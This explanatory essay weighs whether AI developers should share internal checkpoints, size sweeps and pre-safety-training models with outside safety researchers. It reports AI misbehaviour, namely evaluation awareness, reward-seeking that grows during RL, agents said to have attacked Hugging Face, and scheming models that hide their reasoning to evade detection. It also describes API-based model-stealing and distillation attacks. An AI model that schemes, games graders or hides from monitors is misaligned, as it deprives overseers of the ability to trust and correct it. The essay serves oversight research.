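# Should AI developers share internal checkpoints and size sweeps with outside safety researchers?

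## What developers hold that outside researchers cannot see

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable language models, which are programs that write text and computer code and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer on their own. Customers use the finished models, but the companies also keep models that they don't release to the public. Some are smaller versions that share the finished model's design and training methods, some are copies from partway through training, and some date from before the company trained the model to refuse harmful requests. A number of safety researchers outside the companies have asked for access to these unreleased models. They want to estimate how safety-relevant behaviour changes as models grow, so that they can draw conclusions about models that do not exist yet. Developers say that such access would expose trade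 secrets and create security risks.

### From pretraining to release

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces from a given input. Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. If a user types a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a model's size is its number of parameters. "Scale" can mean either, since developers usually increase them together.

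Developers then train the base model to follow instructions and put it through reinforcement learning (RL). In capability-focused RL, the model attempts tasks, often in mathematics or programming, where software can check the result. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* collects OpenAI's public statements about o3, which was its flagship (a developer's main released model of a given generation) in May 2025. In one, OpenAI says it raised training compute by another order of magnitude, this time in RL.

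In a simplified pipeline, safety training comes last. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests and to behave acceptably in other ways. OpenAI reports that it trained o3 to refuse to identify people from photographs, and to refuse high-risk biological requests while still answering benign ones. Real pipelines are probably less orderly, since a developer can mix safety examples into RL or go back to an earlier stage. Outsiders rarely learn the actual sequence. Stanford CRFM, for example, gave OpenAI no point for its description of the stages behind o3.

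Developers save a model's parameters at intervals during each stage of training, partly to guard against hardware failure and partly to follow progress. Pretraining produces a series of snapshots that ends in the base model, RL produces another, and safety training produces a third that ends in the flagship. Developers also have much smaller models from before the main run. Because a full-scale run is expensive, they commonly train these first and extrapolate from them to choose its settings.

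### The models in dispute

A *size sweep* is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same data, architecture and training methods, so that scale is the only intended difference between them. A developer's cheaper commercial models can look like a sweep, but the developer may have used different data for them or trained them to imitate the larger model, and outsiders cannot check. If the developer built its small pilot models only to plan pretraining, they never went through RL or safety training, and a sweep for studying how a finished assistant behaves would need both.

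A *checkpoint series* is a set of snapshots of one model from successive points in a training run. A pre-release checkpoint is a single near-final snapshot that testers receive shortly before launch, so it doesn't show how the model changed during training. OpenAI's account of o3 leaves this distinction unclear. The company says that its own staff ran evaluations "throughout training and on intermediate post-trained checkpoints". Outside assessors received what OpenAI calls early checkpoints, along with the launch candidates. "Early" could mean a week before launch or halfway through RL, and the timing determines whether the assessors had any chance of watching a behaviour develop.

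A *pre-safety-training model* is a version saved before safety training, either the base model or a snapshot from capability-focused RL. Developers also train helpful-only models to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, which lets them measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. OpenAI's 71% score for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, comes from a helpful-only version. A helpful-only model has had considerable training beyond the base model, and if the developer trained it on a separate branch, it was never an earlier version of the flagship. An offer of "the model without safeguards" is therefore hard to evaluate until the developer says which model it means.

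One snapshot can belong to more than one of these kinds. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late checkpoint from o3's capability-focused RL run. Neither had gone through safety training, so both are pre-safety-training models as well as points in a checkpoint series. An earlier study of what access safety researchers need, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), used even looser categories. It listed training snapshots separately but put models of different sizes and models with different amounts of fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) together under "model families".

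Their review of 66 safety papers also suggests who gets to work with internal models. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied models that the researchers or their employer had built, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. The review dates from April 2023, and its totals lean towards industry because it began from the companies' own publications, but the contrast between the two groups is large.

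### What a safety trend is

Safety trend research estimates how safety-relevant behaviours change with scale, over the course of training, or from one generation of models to the next. Suppose researchers give several models the same 1,000 test conversations and count how often each model writes that it is probably taking a test. This behaviour matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. OpenAI states on its alignment research blog that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. The researchers then plot the rate of this behaviour against the logarithm of training compute. The slope is the change in the rate for each tenfold increase in compute.

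Suppose outsiders have only two flagship models from one developer. Flagship A took 10^25 FLOP to train and mentions a test in 10% of conversations. Flagship B took 10^26 FLOP and does so in 25%. The rate appears to rise by 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute, so a naive forecast for a 10^27 FLOP model is 40%.

The trouble is that B differs from A in more than scale. Between the two generations the developer changed the data, lengthened the RL stage and rewrote the safety training. The 15 points are the sum of two unknowns:

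observed change = effect of scale + effect of the new recipe

If B's recipe would have given 20% at A's compute, then scale contributed 5 percentage points and the recipe contributed 10. If it would have given 8%, then scale contributed 17 points and the new recipe subtracted 2. Both explanations fit the public data exactly. A third flagship would add another measurement, but it would also introduce another recipe. Researchers can assume that the effects of recipe changes average out over many generations, but that is a strong assumption when developers revise their recipes and raise compute at the same time.

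### What developers disclose about scale

The horizontal axis is uncertain too, because many developers don't disclose how much compute they used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. Only IBM and Writer, two companies that sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute of the final training run. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic model information, which includes size and architecture. Anthropic scored some points there but none on compute. Wan and colleagues note that the developers whose models rank highest in outside estimates of compute disclose the least. Those are the models for which trend researchers most need the numbers.

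Those scores are for the flagship models of May 2025. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, finds no improvement since. For several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, developers no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration. As the chapter notes, outsiders can still estimate training compute independently, but errors in those estimates carry over into the slope. If the real gap in compute between A and B could be anything from fivefold to twentyfold, the same 15 points imply a slope of between 12 and 21 points per tenfold increase, even before accounting for differences in training recipes.

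Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, solve part of this problem because their sizes are public. But their training recipes still differ, which complicates research on evaluation awareness (the ability to tell a test from real use). *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for an internal signal that separates test prompts from ordinary ones, and reports that it follows a power law across 15 models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The main analysis left out the Qwen models, which did not show the expected rise with size, and included only two Llama 3.1 models and one GPT-OSS model. With so few sizes per family, much of the curve must come from comparisons between recipes. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested the power law on 11 models from three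 families and did not find it. Within Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the signal rose and fell with size, or weakened as the models grew.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to behaviour by asking 37 open models whether a transcript came from a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.714, against 0.819 for humans. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of only about 0.07. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family, and the largest of these gains exceeded the gain associated with a hundredfold increase in size. Some of the disagreement between the studies may arise because they do not measure quite the same thing. Even so, this result is a reason for caution when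 inferring the effect of scale from a mixed collection of models.

### Which question each kind of model could answer

A size sweep would separate the two unknowns in the invented example. Suppose the developer shares five models trained to B's recipe, at tenfold steps in compute from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and their rates are 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. The rate rises 5 points with each tenfold increase in compute. At A's level of compute, the model trained to B's recipe has a rate of 20%, compared with 10% for A, so the new recipe accounts for the other 10 points. The precision of the slope estimate depends on how many models the sweep contains and how widely they are spaced in compute. The slope may also differ for the next recipe.

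A checkpoint series shows when in training a behaviour appears. Suppose B's snapshots give 12% at the start of RL, 13% halfway through and 40% at the end. Most of the behaviour then arose in the second half of RL, and the developer can check which tasks it introduced there. OpenAI studied several o3 checkpoints and found that, over the course of RL, the model increasingly sided with the grader when the grader's preferences conflicted with those of another authority. A checkpoint series is a poor substitute for a size sweep, because a large model halfway through training is not equivalent to a small model that has finished, and because the amount and kind of training change together along the series.

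The invented model B was at 40% when RL ended and 25% when it was released. Only someone with the pre-safety-training model can see that drop. It has at least two explanations, with very different implications for safety. Safety training may have removed the model's tendency to suspect a test, or it may have taught the model to stop mentioning the suspicion. Comparing the two versions is not enough to settle which. A reader of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* came across a real case, in which the released o3 scored lower than two of its RL checkpoints. The reader tentatively suggested that safety-focused training can undo a drive towards reward "or at least" mask it.

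### Auditing one model and estimating a trend

Much outside testing before a launch is auditing, which is easy to mistake for trend research because both can use the same tests. An auditor wants to know whether one particular model is safe enough to release. This requires the exact model, preferably with the safeguards that will ship with it, and may require examining its internals or trying to train the safeguards away. From B's 25%, an auditor learns that the model suspected a test in a quarter of the conversations and that its good behaviour there deserves less trust. A trend researcher can do little with that figure without results from other models to compare it with. Bucknall and Trager observe that fairly modest permissions, namely sending prompts, reading the answers, and perhaps comparing a family of models, would let outsiders study abilities that appear only above a certain size.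 Trend research of the kind in the example similarly needs many models but can often make do with shallow access to each. A single pre-release checkpoint may be enough for even a deep audit and still leave the slope of the trend unknown. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to some internal systems, could in principle do either job, depending on which models the developer opens.

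## The case for giving outside researchers internal models

### Early calls for research access

The earliest calls for this kind of access came from people who wanted outsiders to study the models scientifically. *Sharing Powerful AI Models* (Shevlane, 2022), a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, described structured access, in which a developer lets people use and study a model under agreed conditions but keeps the parameters private. OpenAI already did this with GPT-3, letting researchers send it text and read the output through an application programming interface (API), a channel for automated requests. Shevlane wanted developers to also offer several checkpoints from earlier in training, so that outsiders could study how a model's capabilities and behaviour evolved. He cited the precedent of a DeepMind paper that traced the progress of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, over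 its training. He also suggested special logins with deeper access than customers get, and a system in which researchers submit code and the developer runs it on the model and returns only the results.

He had academics in mind. They could no longer afford to build large models, but he thought they were well placed to work out how such models function. He also doubted that any company working alone could deal with the safety problems of its models or convince potential users to trust them.

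To learn what access researchers needed, Bucknall and Trager recorded by hand which forms of access 66 safety papers used and interviewed 12 researchers. Papers on alignment (getting models to do what people intend) and on evaluation made heavy use of model families. Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said that the access available largely determined which projects they took on, and one recalled a lab passing over entire projects for this reason.

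Eight interviewees complained that developers revealed too little about the models they offered. One published example is similar to the problem of separating the effects of scale from those of the training recipe. A team studying the effect of instruction tuning left out a comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3, both OpenAI models, because it could not tell whether the tuning was the only difference between them. In another case, a researcher attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, and learned after publication that the model had received no such training.

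Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a research API for sufficiently trusted researchers with sufficiently relevant projects. The API would give them more information about each model, the probabilities it assigns to each possible next fragment of text, continued access to old versions, the ability to fine-tune, and families of models that differ in one respect, such as size (a size sweep). Bucknall and Trager list training snapshots as a possible form of access but do not include them in their recommendations. Twelve interviews from 2023 are weak evidence of what the field wants now, though the complaint about undisclosed differences between models still applies.

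Stein-Perlman (2024), in *AI labs can boost external safety research*, asked for a different set of things: early access to new models, permission to fine-tune them, helpful-only versions, the option to turn off moderation filters, the model's probabilities for the next fragment of text, and activations, which are the intermediate values a model computes as it processes text. These are useful for experiments on a single model. For example, a researcher needs to be able to train a model to test whether a bad habit survives further training. Stein-Perlman also reviewed what each developer had done so far, and credited Microsoft and xAI with nothing.

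His short companion note, *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers*, adds that a developer could give a moderate number of researchers limited access and still keep control of the model. Both pieces are explicitly about research, not auditing, and neither mentions smaller models or training checkpoints. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) recorded cases of deeper access, including employee-level access to Anthropic for one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and a public OpenAI service for fine-tuning with RL.

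### Apollo Research on what a finished model can hide

By 2026 the most developed argument was about what tests of a finished model can miss. In May, Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, cited evaluation awareness as a reason to give outside evaluators access to models' internal workings, partly because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so.

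In July, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) extended the argument from the finished model to its training. A training-run assessment is an in-depth analysis of everything between pretraining and release. Its main target is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities. Apollo limits the term to goals that stay fairly stable across conversations, and worries most about goals ambitious enough to lead to a loss of human control.

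According to Apollo, a scheming model escapes detection only if it meets two conditions. First, it must be competently covert, never misbehaving in an obvious way while its developer is able to catch it. Second, its reasoning must be opaque, so that researchers cannot form good hypotheses about what it would do in other circumstances. Developers can catch a careless schemer with ordinary behavioural tests, and a careful one by reading its reasoning if that reasoning is legible. But a model that recognises tests, behaves well in them and no longer writes down why could meet both conditions and go undetected.

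Intermediate checkpoints help if the model revealed more of its reasoning earlier in training. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that has only just learned to please its graders to protect some other goal may have to work out that strategy in writing, but after many repetitions it may not need to. Apollo thinks that such tendencies could spike partway through training and then become hard to see, either because the model has internalised them or because later training has removed the visible signs.

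In a hypothetical example, assessors find this kind of reasoning in 0%, 1%, 8%, 2% and 0% of test conversations at five successive checkpoints. Testing only the last checkpoint would miss the tendency, while testing all five would show that it existed, when it appeared, and which part of training to search for the cause. The same figures would fit a harmless history in which training produced a bad habit and then removed it. To find out whether that happened, the assessor would have to examine the training itself.

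The argument's weak point is its assumption that scheming is substantially easier to detect during training than afterwards. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this, but considers it likely and thinks the practice would be worth establishing even if the assumption were only plausible. It also concedes that scheming could arise in a form that nobody can detect at any stage, and that nobody knows how to test for scheming correctly because no one has yet seen a scheming model emerge in the wild. The comparison of two o3 checkpoints, published later that month, found that reward-seeking, which is related to scheming but distinct from it, rises during RL.

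### Three depths of assessment, and who should carry them out

Apollo sorts assessments by what the assessor can see. In a checkpoint evaluation, the assessor tests snapshots and sees neither the training data nor the algorithms. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the transcripts, or let the assessor query the snapshots through an API. Apollo considers the API version strictly more useful because the assessor can follow up on a strange answer, but thinks developers should start piloting the fixed tests immediately.

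A data inspection covers the worked examples that the model learned to imitate, the RL tasks and their graders, and the records of the model's attempts at those tasks. Checkpoint tests show how a model behaves in an assessor's scenarios, but only the training records can show whether it behaved that way in training and was rewarded for it. The records also matter for choosing a remedy, because one faulty dataset is easier to fix than a pressure present in hundreds of RL tasks. Apollo worries that company teams will have an incentive to blame every failure on a faulty dataset.

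In a process review, the developer shares a log of what it noticed during the run and what it changed in response. Suppose staff find alarming passages in the model's chain of thought and add training examples with nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible. But if they do it often enough, they are in effect selecting for reasoning that looks good, and the chain of thought becomes weaker evidence about what the model is doing. Apollo admits that nobody knows how much of this is too much.

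Apollo gives three reasons to involve outside researchers, even though developers already study their own training runs and know them far better than an outsider could. First, company teams mostly look for problems that make a model less capable or less usable, and a model that hides its scheming well shows neither problem. Apollo's impression is that these teams are also rushed and short of resources. Second, if a developer announces that no checkpoint ever gamed its training for the sake of a hidden goal, the public has to take the claim on trust because the evidence consists of trade secrets. An independent assessor could examine that evidence and publish only the conclusion. Third, an outside organisation could build up expertise by working with several developers, although that requires more than a one-off deal with one cooperative company. Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since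 it says it intends to carry out such assessments itself.

Apollo suggests specific ways to limit the exposure. Some information, such as training data or chains of thought, is valuable to a competitor only in bulk, so a developer can keep the analysis on its own machines and restrict how much data leaves them. A detail of the algorithm may fit in a sentence, so the standard protection for it is a confidentiality agreement. For a first data inspection, the two sides could share only the training data from between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, or they could practise on an old training run. Apollo also points out that assessments can take place during training, whereas tests of a final model can delay its release.

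Apollo has since arranged an assessment of this kind. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Apollo, one of the four, is to receive selected checkpoints and training data to assess, among other claims, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers.

### Investigating incidents

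METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has asked for access that would let outsiders explain a particular failure. It published a framework on 28 July 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Updates* page, the framework covers the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access it might require and how to share the findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that the questions about root causes include whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. Investigators would need to run every model involved, recreate similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR expects a full investigation to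 take weeks or months.

The framework applies after a model has misbehaved, so it does not have to assume that the model is hiding anything. That makes it easier to defend than Apollo's argument, but investigators start late. To trace a behaviour to one RL run, they would in practice want snapshots from before and after that run.

In mid-October METR proposed general terms for outside assessments. Developers would allow private interviews with staff, let assessors publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). These terms protect an assessor's independence but don't specify which models the assessor sees. A commenter on the forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* had earlier suggested that once ten people at a company can use a model,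 at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. This rule would give METR access well before launch, but still to one model at a time.

### Using a model and studying it

Another argument concerns who gets to work with the best tools. *Model access for third-parties* (2026), a forum post, warns of a growing gap between the models available to company employees and those available to outside safety researchers, auditors, grantmakers and others. The post lists five possible causes, the first of which its author expects to be the most severe: companies may never release their best models, release them late, wrap them in safeguards, charge too much for them, or withhold the means to adapt them to particular tasks.

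The author's main concern is that if AI speeds up research by a growing amount, a fixed delay in access will put outside researchers further behind each year. The post illustrates this with figures from a forecasting model. In June 2028, the best internal model makes software research 2.8 times as fast, and a model six months older makes it about 1.5 times as fast, so insiders work a little under twice as fast as outsiders. By February 2029, the figures are 84 and 3.3, and insiders work about 25 times as fast. The author thinks this overstates the gap, since outsiders often do work that AI speeds up less than software research. The figures also depend on all of the forecast's assumptions.

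A commenter who agreed with the post distinguished between using AI to speed up one's own work and studying AI itself. People who want help with coding or analysis need the most capable model, with few refusals and at a tolerable price, while people who study models benefit more from fine-tuning, access to model internals, and the ability to write the start of a model's answer and see how it continues. The commenter considered both kinds of access about equally important. They also expected most safety researchers to be outside the leading company when their work matters most, if only because most companies will not be the leader.

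The two needs overlap. The post's author guessed that safeguards would not be much of an obstacle, but several readers replied that they already were. One said cybersecurity filters had caused trouble in research on controlling AI systems. Another, from METR, wrote that being permanently subject to the safeguards on Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, would badly impair METR's ability to measure how well models do AI research. On models that have not been through safety training, one participant recalled that OpenAI had freely given outsiders the GPT-4 base model, which most of them had little use for, and that developers held back helpful-only models.

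Participants also disagreed about whether outside organisations should disclose any special access they have. Some thought that disclosure would attract hackers and prompt other groups to pester the developers. Others objected that safety organisations should not make the developers' arguments for them. Nobody can say with confidence how large the gap is while some organisations keep their access private.

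### The common argument

Most of these calls depend on some version of the following argument.

1. Some important questions about AI safety cannot be answered from released models alone. (Empirical)
2. Models that developers keep to themselves would help to answer them. (Empirical)
3. Developers will not answer these questions thoroughly and credibly on their own. (Empirical)
4. Outside researchers would make real progress if they had access. (Empirical)
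5. Developers can provide access in a form whose benefits exceed its costs in leaked secrets, security risk and staff time. (Partly empirical, partly a judgement about how to weigh unlike things)
6. Developers ought to provide access when the benefits exceed the costs, even though the developers bear most of the costs. (Moral)

Therefore, developers should give outside researchers access to some internal models.

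The evidence for these premises is uneven. The first is fairly secure because Bucknall and Trager found that researchers abandon projects and leave out comparisons when they lack access. The second premise matters most for hidden misalignment, and Apollo Research supports it mainly by reasoning about how training probably works. The third rests on arguments about incentives and on Apollo's impressions of company teams, which an insider might dispute. Evidence on the fourth was bound to be scarce while few outsiders had access. Developers direct most of their replies at the fifth.

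### From auditing to trends

The argument does not specify which internal models developers should share, and the calls differ on that point.

| Call | Main purpose | Asks for a checkpoint series? | Asks for a size sweep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane | Research | Yes | No |
| Bucknall and Trager | Research and evaluation | Listed, not recommended | Yes |
| Stein-Perlman | Research | No | No |
| Comment under *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* | Auditing | No | No |
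| Apollo Research, May 2026 | Auditing | No | No |
| Apollo Research, July 2026 | Auditing | Yes | No |
| METR's July framework, as described by The Decoder | Auditing after an incident | Implied | No |
| METR's October terms, as described by Reuters | Auditing | No | No |
| *Model access for third-parties* | Using models | No | No |

Five of the nine calls are for auditing, and only one includes a size sweep. The nine are not a systematic sample, but the pattern is clear enough to rule out the common assumption that an argument for sharing checkpoints also justifies sharing size sweeps. Apollo's argument supports sharing snapshots of one large model, but not the smaller models in its family, because an auditor can judge the large model without them.

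An advocate of size sweeps has to make several further claims. One is that somebody would act on the slope. For instance, a developer or regulator might require stronger monitoring if a tenfold increase in compute tends to double the rate at which models recognise tests. Another is that public models leave the slope too uncertain to guide such a decision, and that a sweep would reduce the uncertainty enough to change the decision. This claim is quantitative, and none of the nine calls includes a calculation to support it.

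Advocates must also believe that the trend continues beyond the largest model in the sweep. In interviews by Bucknall and Trager, seven of the 12 researchers brought up emergent abilities, which are absent in small models and present in larger ones. Such abilities are a good reason to compare sizes, but they also make it harder to predict a larger model's behaviour from smaller ones. If a behaviour occurs at a rate of 0% in the four smallest models and 25% in the fifth, a researcher who had only the first four would have forecast 0% for the fifth.

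Premise 3 also needs a separate defence. Apollo's point about credibility applies most strongly to a developer that clears its own product for release. A developer has less to gain from misreporting how a behaviour varies across five small research models. It could also run the tests and publish the rates itself, or release analog models, which are small public stand-ins for the originals. An advocate of outside access would have to argue that developers won't do this, or that people will only think of the useful tests if they can explore the models freely.

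In other respects trend research asks for less than auditing does. Besides needing only shallow access to each model, researchers can do without the models' absolute sizes. Bucknall and Trager note that the relative sizes of a family's members may be enough to study how behaviour scales. The same holds for compute, because the slope depends only on ratios:

slope = change in rate ÷ log10(ratio of training compute)

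A developer could share a size sweep without revealing how much compute each model used, because researchers need only the models' relative compute to forecast the next one's behaviour. Suppose three models used 1, 10 and 100 times some undisclosed amount of compute and show a behaviour in 5%, 10% and 15% of conversations. The rate rises by 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, whatever the undisclosed amount is.

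Apollo's suggestion of practising on old training runs also suits trend research better than audits, because an auditor eventually has to see the model that is about to ship. A size sweep built with a superseded recipe can still show how much of a behaviour came from scale in that generation, and it exposes less that a competitor would want. But the more the developer's recipe has changed since then, the weaker the grounds for applying the sweep's trend to the next model.

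## Commercial and security objections

Developers worry that rivals could use their internal models to build better products more cheaply, and that thieves or malicious users could use the models to do harm. Their public statements mostly concern finished models and visiting auditors, so the case against sharing a size sweep is partly inferred from what they protect elsewhere.

### What a scaling curve gives away

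In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) explains that companies may not want to disclose training compute because competitors could use it to infer a model's performance and cost. He is discussing what a company might announce before one training run. A size sweep would reveal more because it pairs compute with performance at several model sizes. Plotting those pairs gives a scaling curve, which shows how much performance a training recipe gets from each unit of compute.

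Suppose a developer shares four models, each labeled with its training compute. Someone gives the models a standard mathematics test, and the results reach a rival, which compares them with scores from its own sweep.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Developer's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 35 | 30 |
| 10^23 | 45 | 40 |
| 10^24 | 55 | 50 |
| 10^25 | 65 | 60 |

Both companies gain 10 points from each tenfold increase in compute, but the developer is always 5 points ahead. To make up those 5 points, the rival would need about 3.2 times as much compute:

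compute advantage = 10^(gap in score ÷ points gained per tenfold increase) = 10^(5 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.2

A rival about to spend $300 million on a training run would learn that the developer could get the same result for about $95 million. Because the two lines are parallel, the rival would also learn that the developer's advantage does not shrink with scale, and that the rival should spend more on finding a better recipe.

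The curve shows how far behind the rival is, but not why. But just knowing that a threefold saving is possible can help a company decide which research to fund. Limiting the study to safety behaviour does not help much either, because anyone who can send the models free-form prompts can also give them a mathematics test.

Hiding the absolute compute figures works better. Suppose the developer labels compute only as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times an undisclosed amount. From the scores alone, the rival cannot tell whether that amount is 10^22 FLOP, which would mean the developer has its 3.2-fold advantage, or 10^22.5 FLOP, which would mean the two curves coincide and the developer has no advantage.

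This protection fails if the rival can work out the compute of any one model in the sweep. That model is most likely to be the flagship, because outsiders already estimate the compute of well-known models. A cautious developer would therefore leave the flagship out, and the study would lose its most informative data point. With or without the flagship, the rival could still see how steep the curve is.

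A developer could hide the ratios as well, by giving each model a position on a secret scale:

position = a + b × log10(training compute)

Here only the developer knows a and b. Researchers can still make a straight-line forecast. If models at positions 0, 1 and 2 show a behaviour in 5%, 10% and 15% of conversations, and the developer says its next flagship will be at 3.5, the forecast is 22.5%. But researchers cannot express the slope per tenfold increase in compute, so they cannot check whether public models show the same slope. They also have to trust the developer to place the next model correctly.

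This objection is much weaker for a study of a single developer's trend if the developer reports only relative compute and leaves out its flagship model. It remains as strong for studies that compare developers at equal compute, because rivals would want to see that comparison.

### Token probabilities and distillation

In 2024, two teams showed that ordinary API access could expose part of a model's design. To choose the next fragment of text, a model computes a list of numbers, whose length is called the model's width. It then multiplies that list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every fragment in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 fragments, while the width is only a few thousand, so every set of scores lies in a space with no more dimensions than the width. An attacker can find the width by collecting enough sets of scores and counting how many are linearly independent.

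*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, with widths of 1,024 and 2,048, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used OpenAI model, at about 4,096, for under $1,000. The attacks used a feature that let customers raise or lower the score of chosen text fragments and then read the resulting probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make this harder.

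The attack is old but still matters for a size sweep. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites it as evidence that outsiders can reconstruct parts of a closed model. A rival who knew the width of each model in a sweep could estimate the models' sizes and then undo the relabelling of the compute axis.

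Developers could address this by returning text without probabilities. Researchers could still measure common behaviours well. If a model shows a behaviour in 10% of conversations, a sample of 1,000 gives the rate with a standard error of just under 1 percentage point. Rare behaviours would be much harder to detect. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing even one case, whereas probabilities can reveal a one-in-10,000 chance of a particular answer after a single query.

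Withholding probabilities doesn't prevent distillation, in which a company trains one model on another model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

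Later accusations involved far more exchanges. Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). In September it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The best models seem to attract distillation in particular. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) covers many kinds of misuse, but the only case involving Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, was distillation.

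The US government has largely backed these claims. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and calls distillation the core of their strategy. The advisory's details deserve some caution because it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, yet dates R1 to early 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain the discrepancy. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and accused the United States of extensively distilling Chinese models.

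Even if every accusation is true, a trend study is a poor way to copy a model. A study of five models with 1,000 conversations each would produce 5,000 exchanges, about a thirtieth as many as in the smallest campaign Anthropic described. Four of the five models would also be weaker than products already on sale. A company that wants Claude's answers does not need to impersonate a safety researcher. Uren describes a grey market that sells Chinese customers access to American models at 70% to 90% below official prices and sells logs of their conversations to model makers.

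Grey-market sellers offer only what developers have released. A late RL snapshot that writes out its full reasoning may be available only through research access. US agencies list the extraction of written reasoning among the more advanced distillation tactics, and researchers who study evaluation awareness want the same text. Anthropic also says that fraudsters most often set up accounts through programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and that it has tightened verification for all of them. So research access has already been a weak point, at least where checks were light.

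Defences against distillation can also spoil research. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies advise developers to vary their answers to suspected distillers, limit the depth of the reasoning, or send the requests to a weaker model without telling the user. A safety study can look suspicious because it sends many similar prompts on one narrow subject. Suppose a sweep's largest model shows a behaviour in 25% of conversations, but the developer silently sends a fifth of the requests to a smaller model that shows it in 5%. The researcher would measure 21% and underestimate how steeply the behaviour increases with model size. Research accounts therefore need a written exemption from these defences, which the developer will grant only to people it has checked.

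### The cost of running old models

Machines running a snapshot for a handful of outside users cannot also serve paying customers. The cost depends greatly on the kind of access. If a developer increases parameters and training data in equal proportion, a tenfold increase in training compute means about 3.2 times as many parameters. If the cost of producing text is proportional to parameters, the relative costs of running the same tests on five models at tenfold steps in compute are 1, 3.2, 10, 32 and 100, or about 146 in total. Running them on twenty snapshots of the largest model would cost 2,000.

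A size sweep may also add training costs, because a developer's small pilot models may never have gone through RL or safety training. If the developer has a finished model at 10^26 FLOP and has to train the other four from scratch, those four will take about 11% as much compute as the finished model. If the main run cost $500 million, they will cost about $56 million, nearly all of it for the 10^25 model. Omitting that model reduces the cost to less than $6 million but leaves a gap in the sweep just below the flagship.

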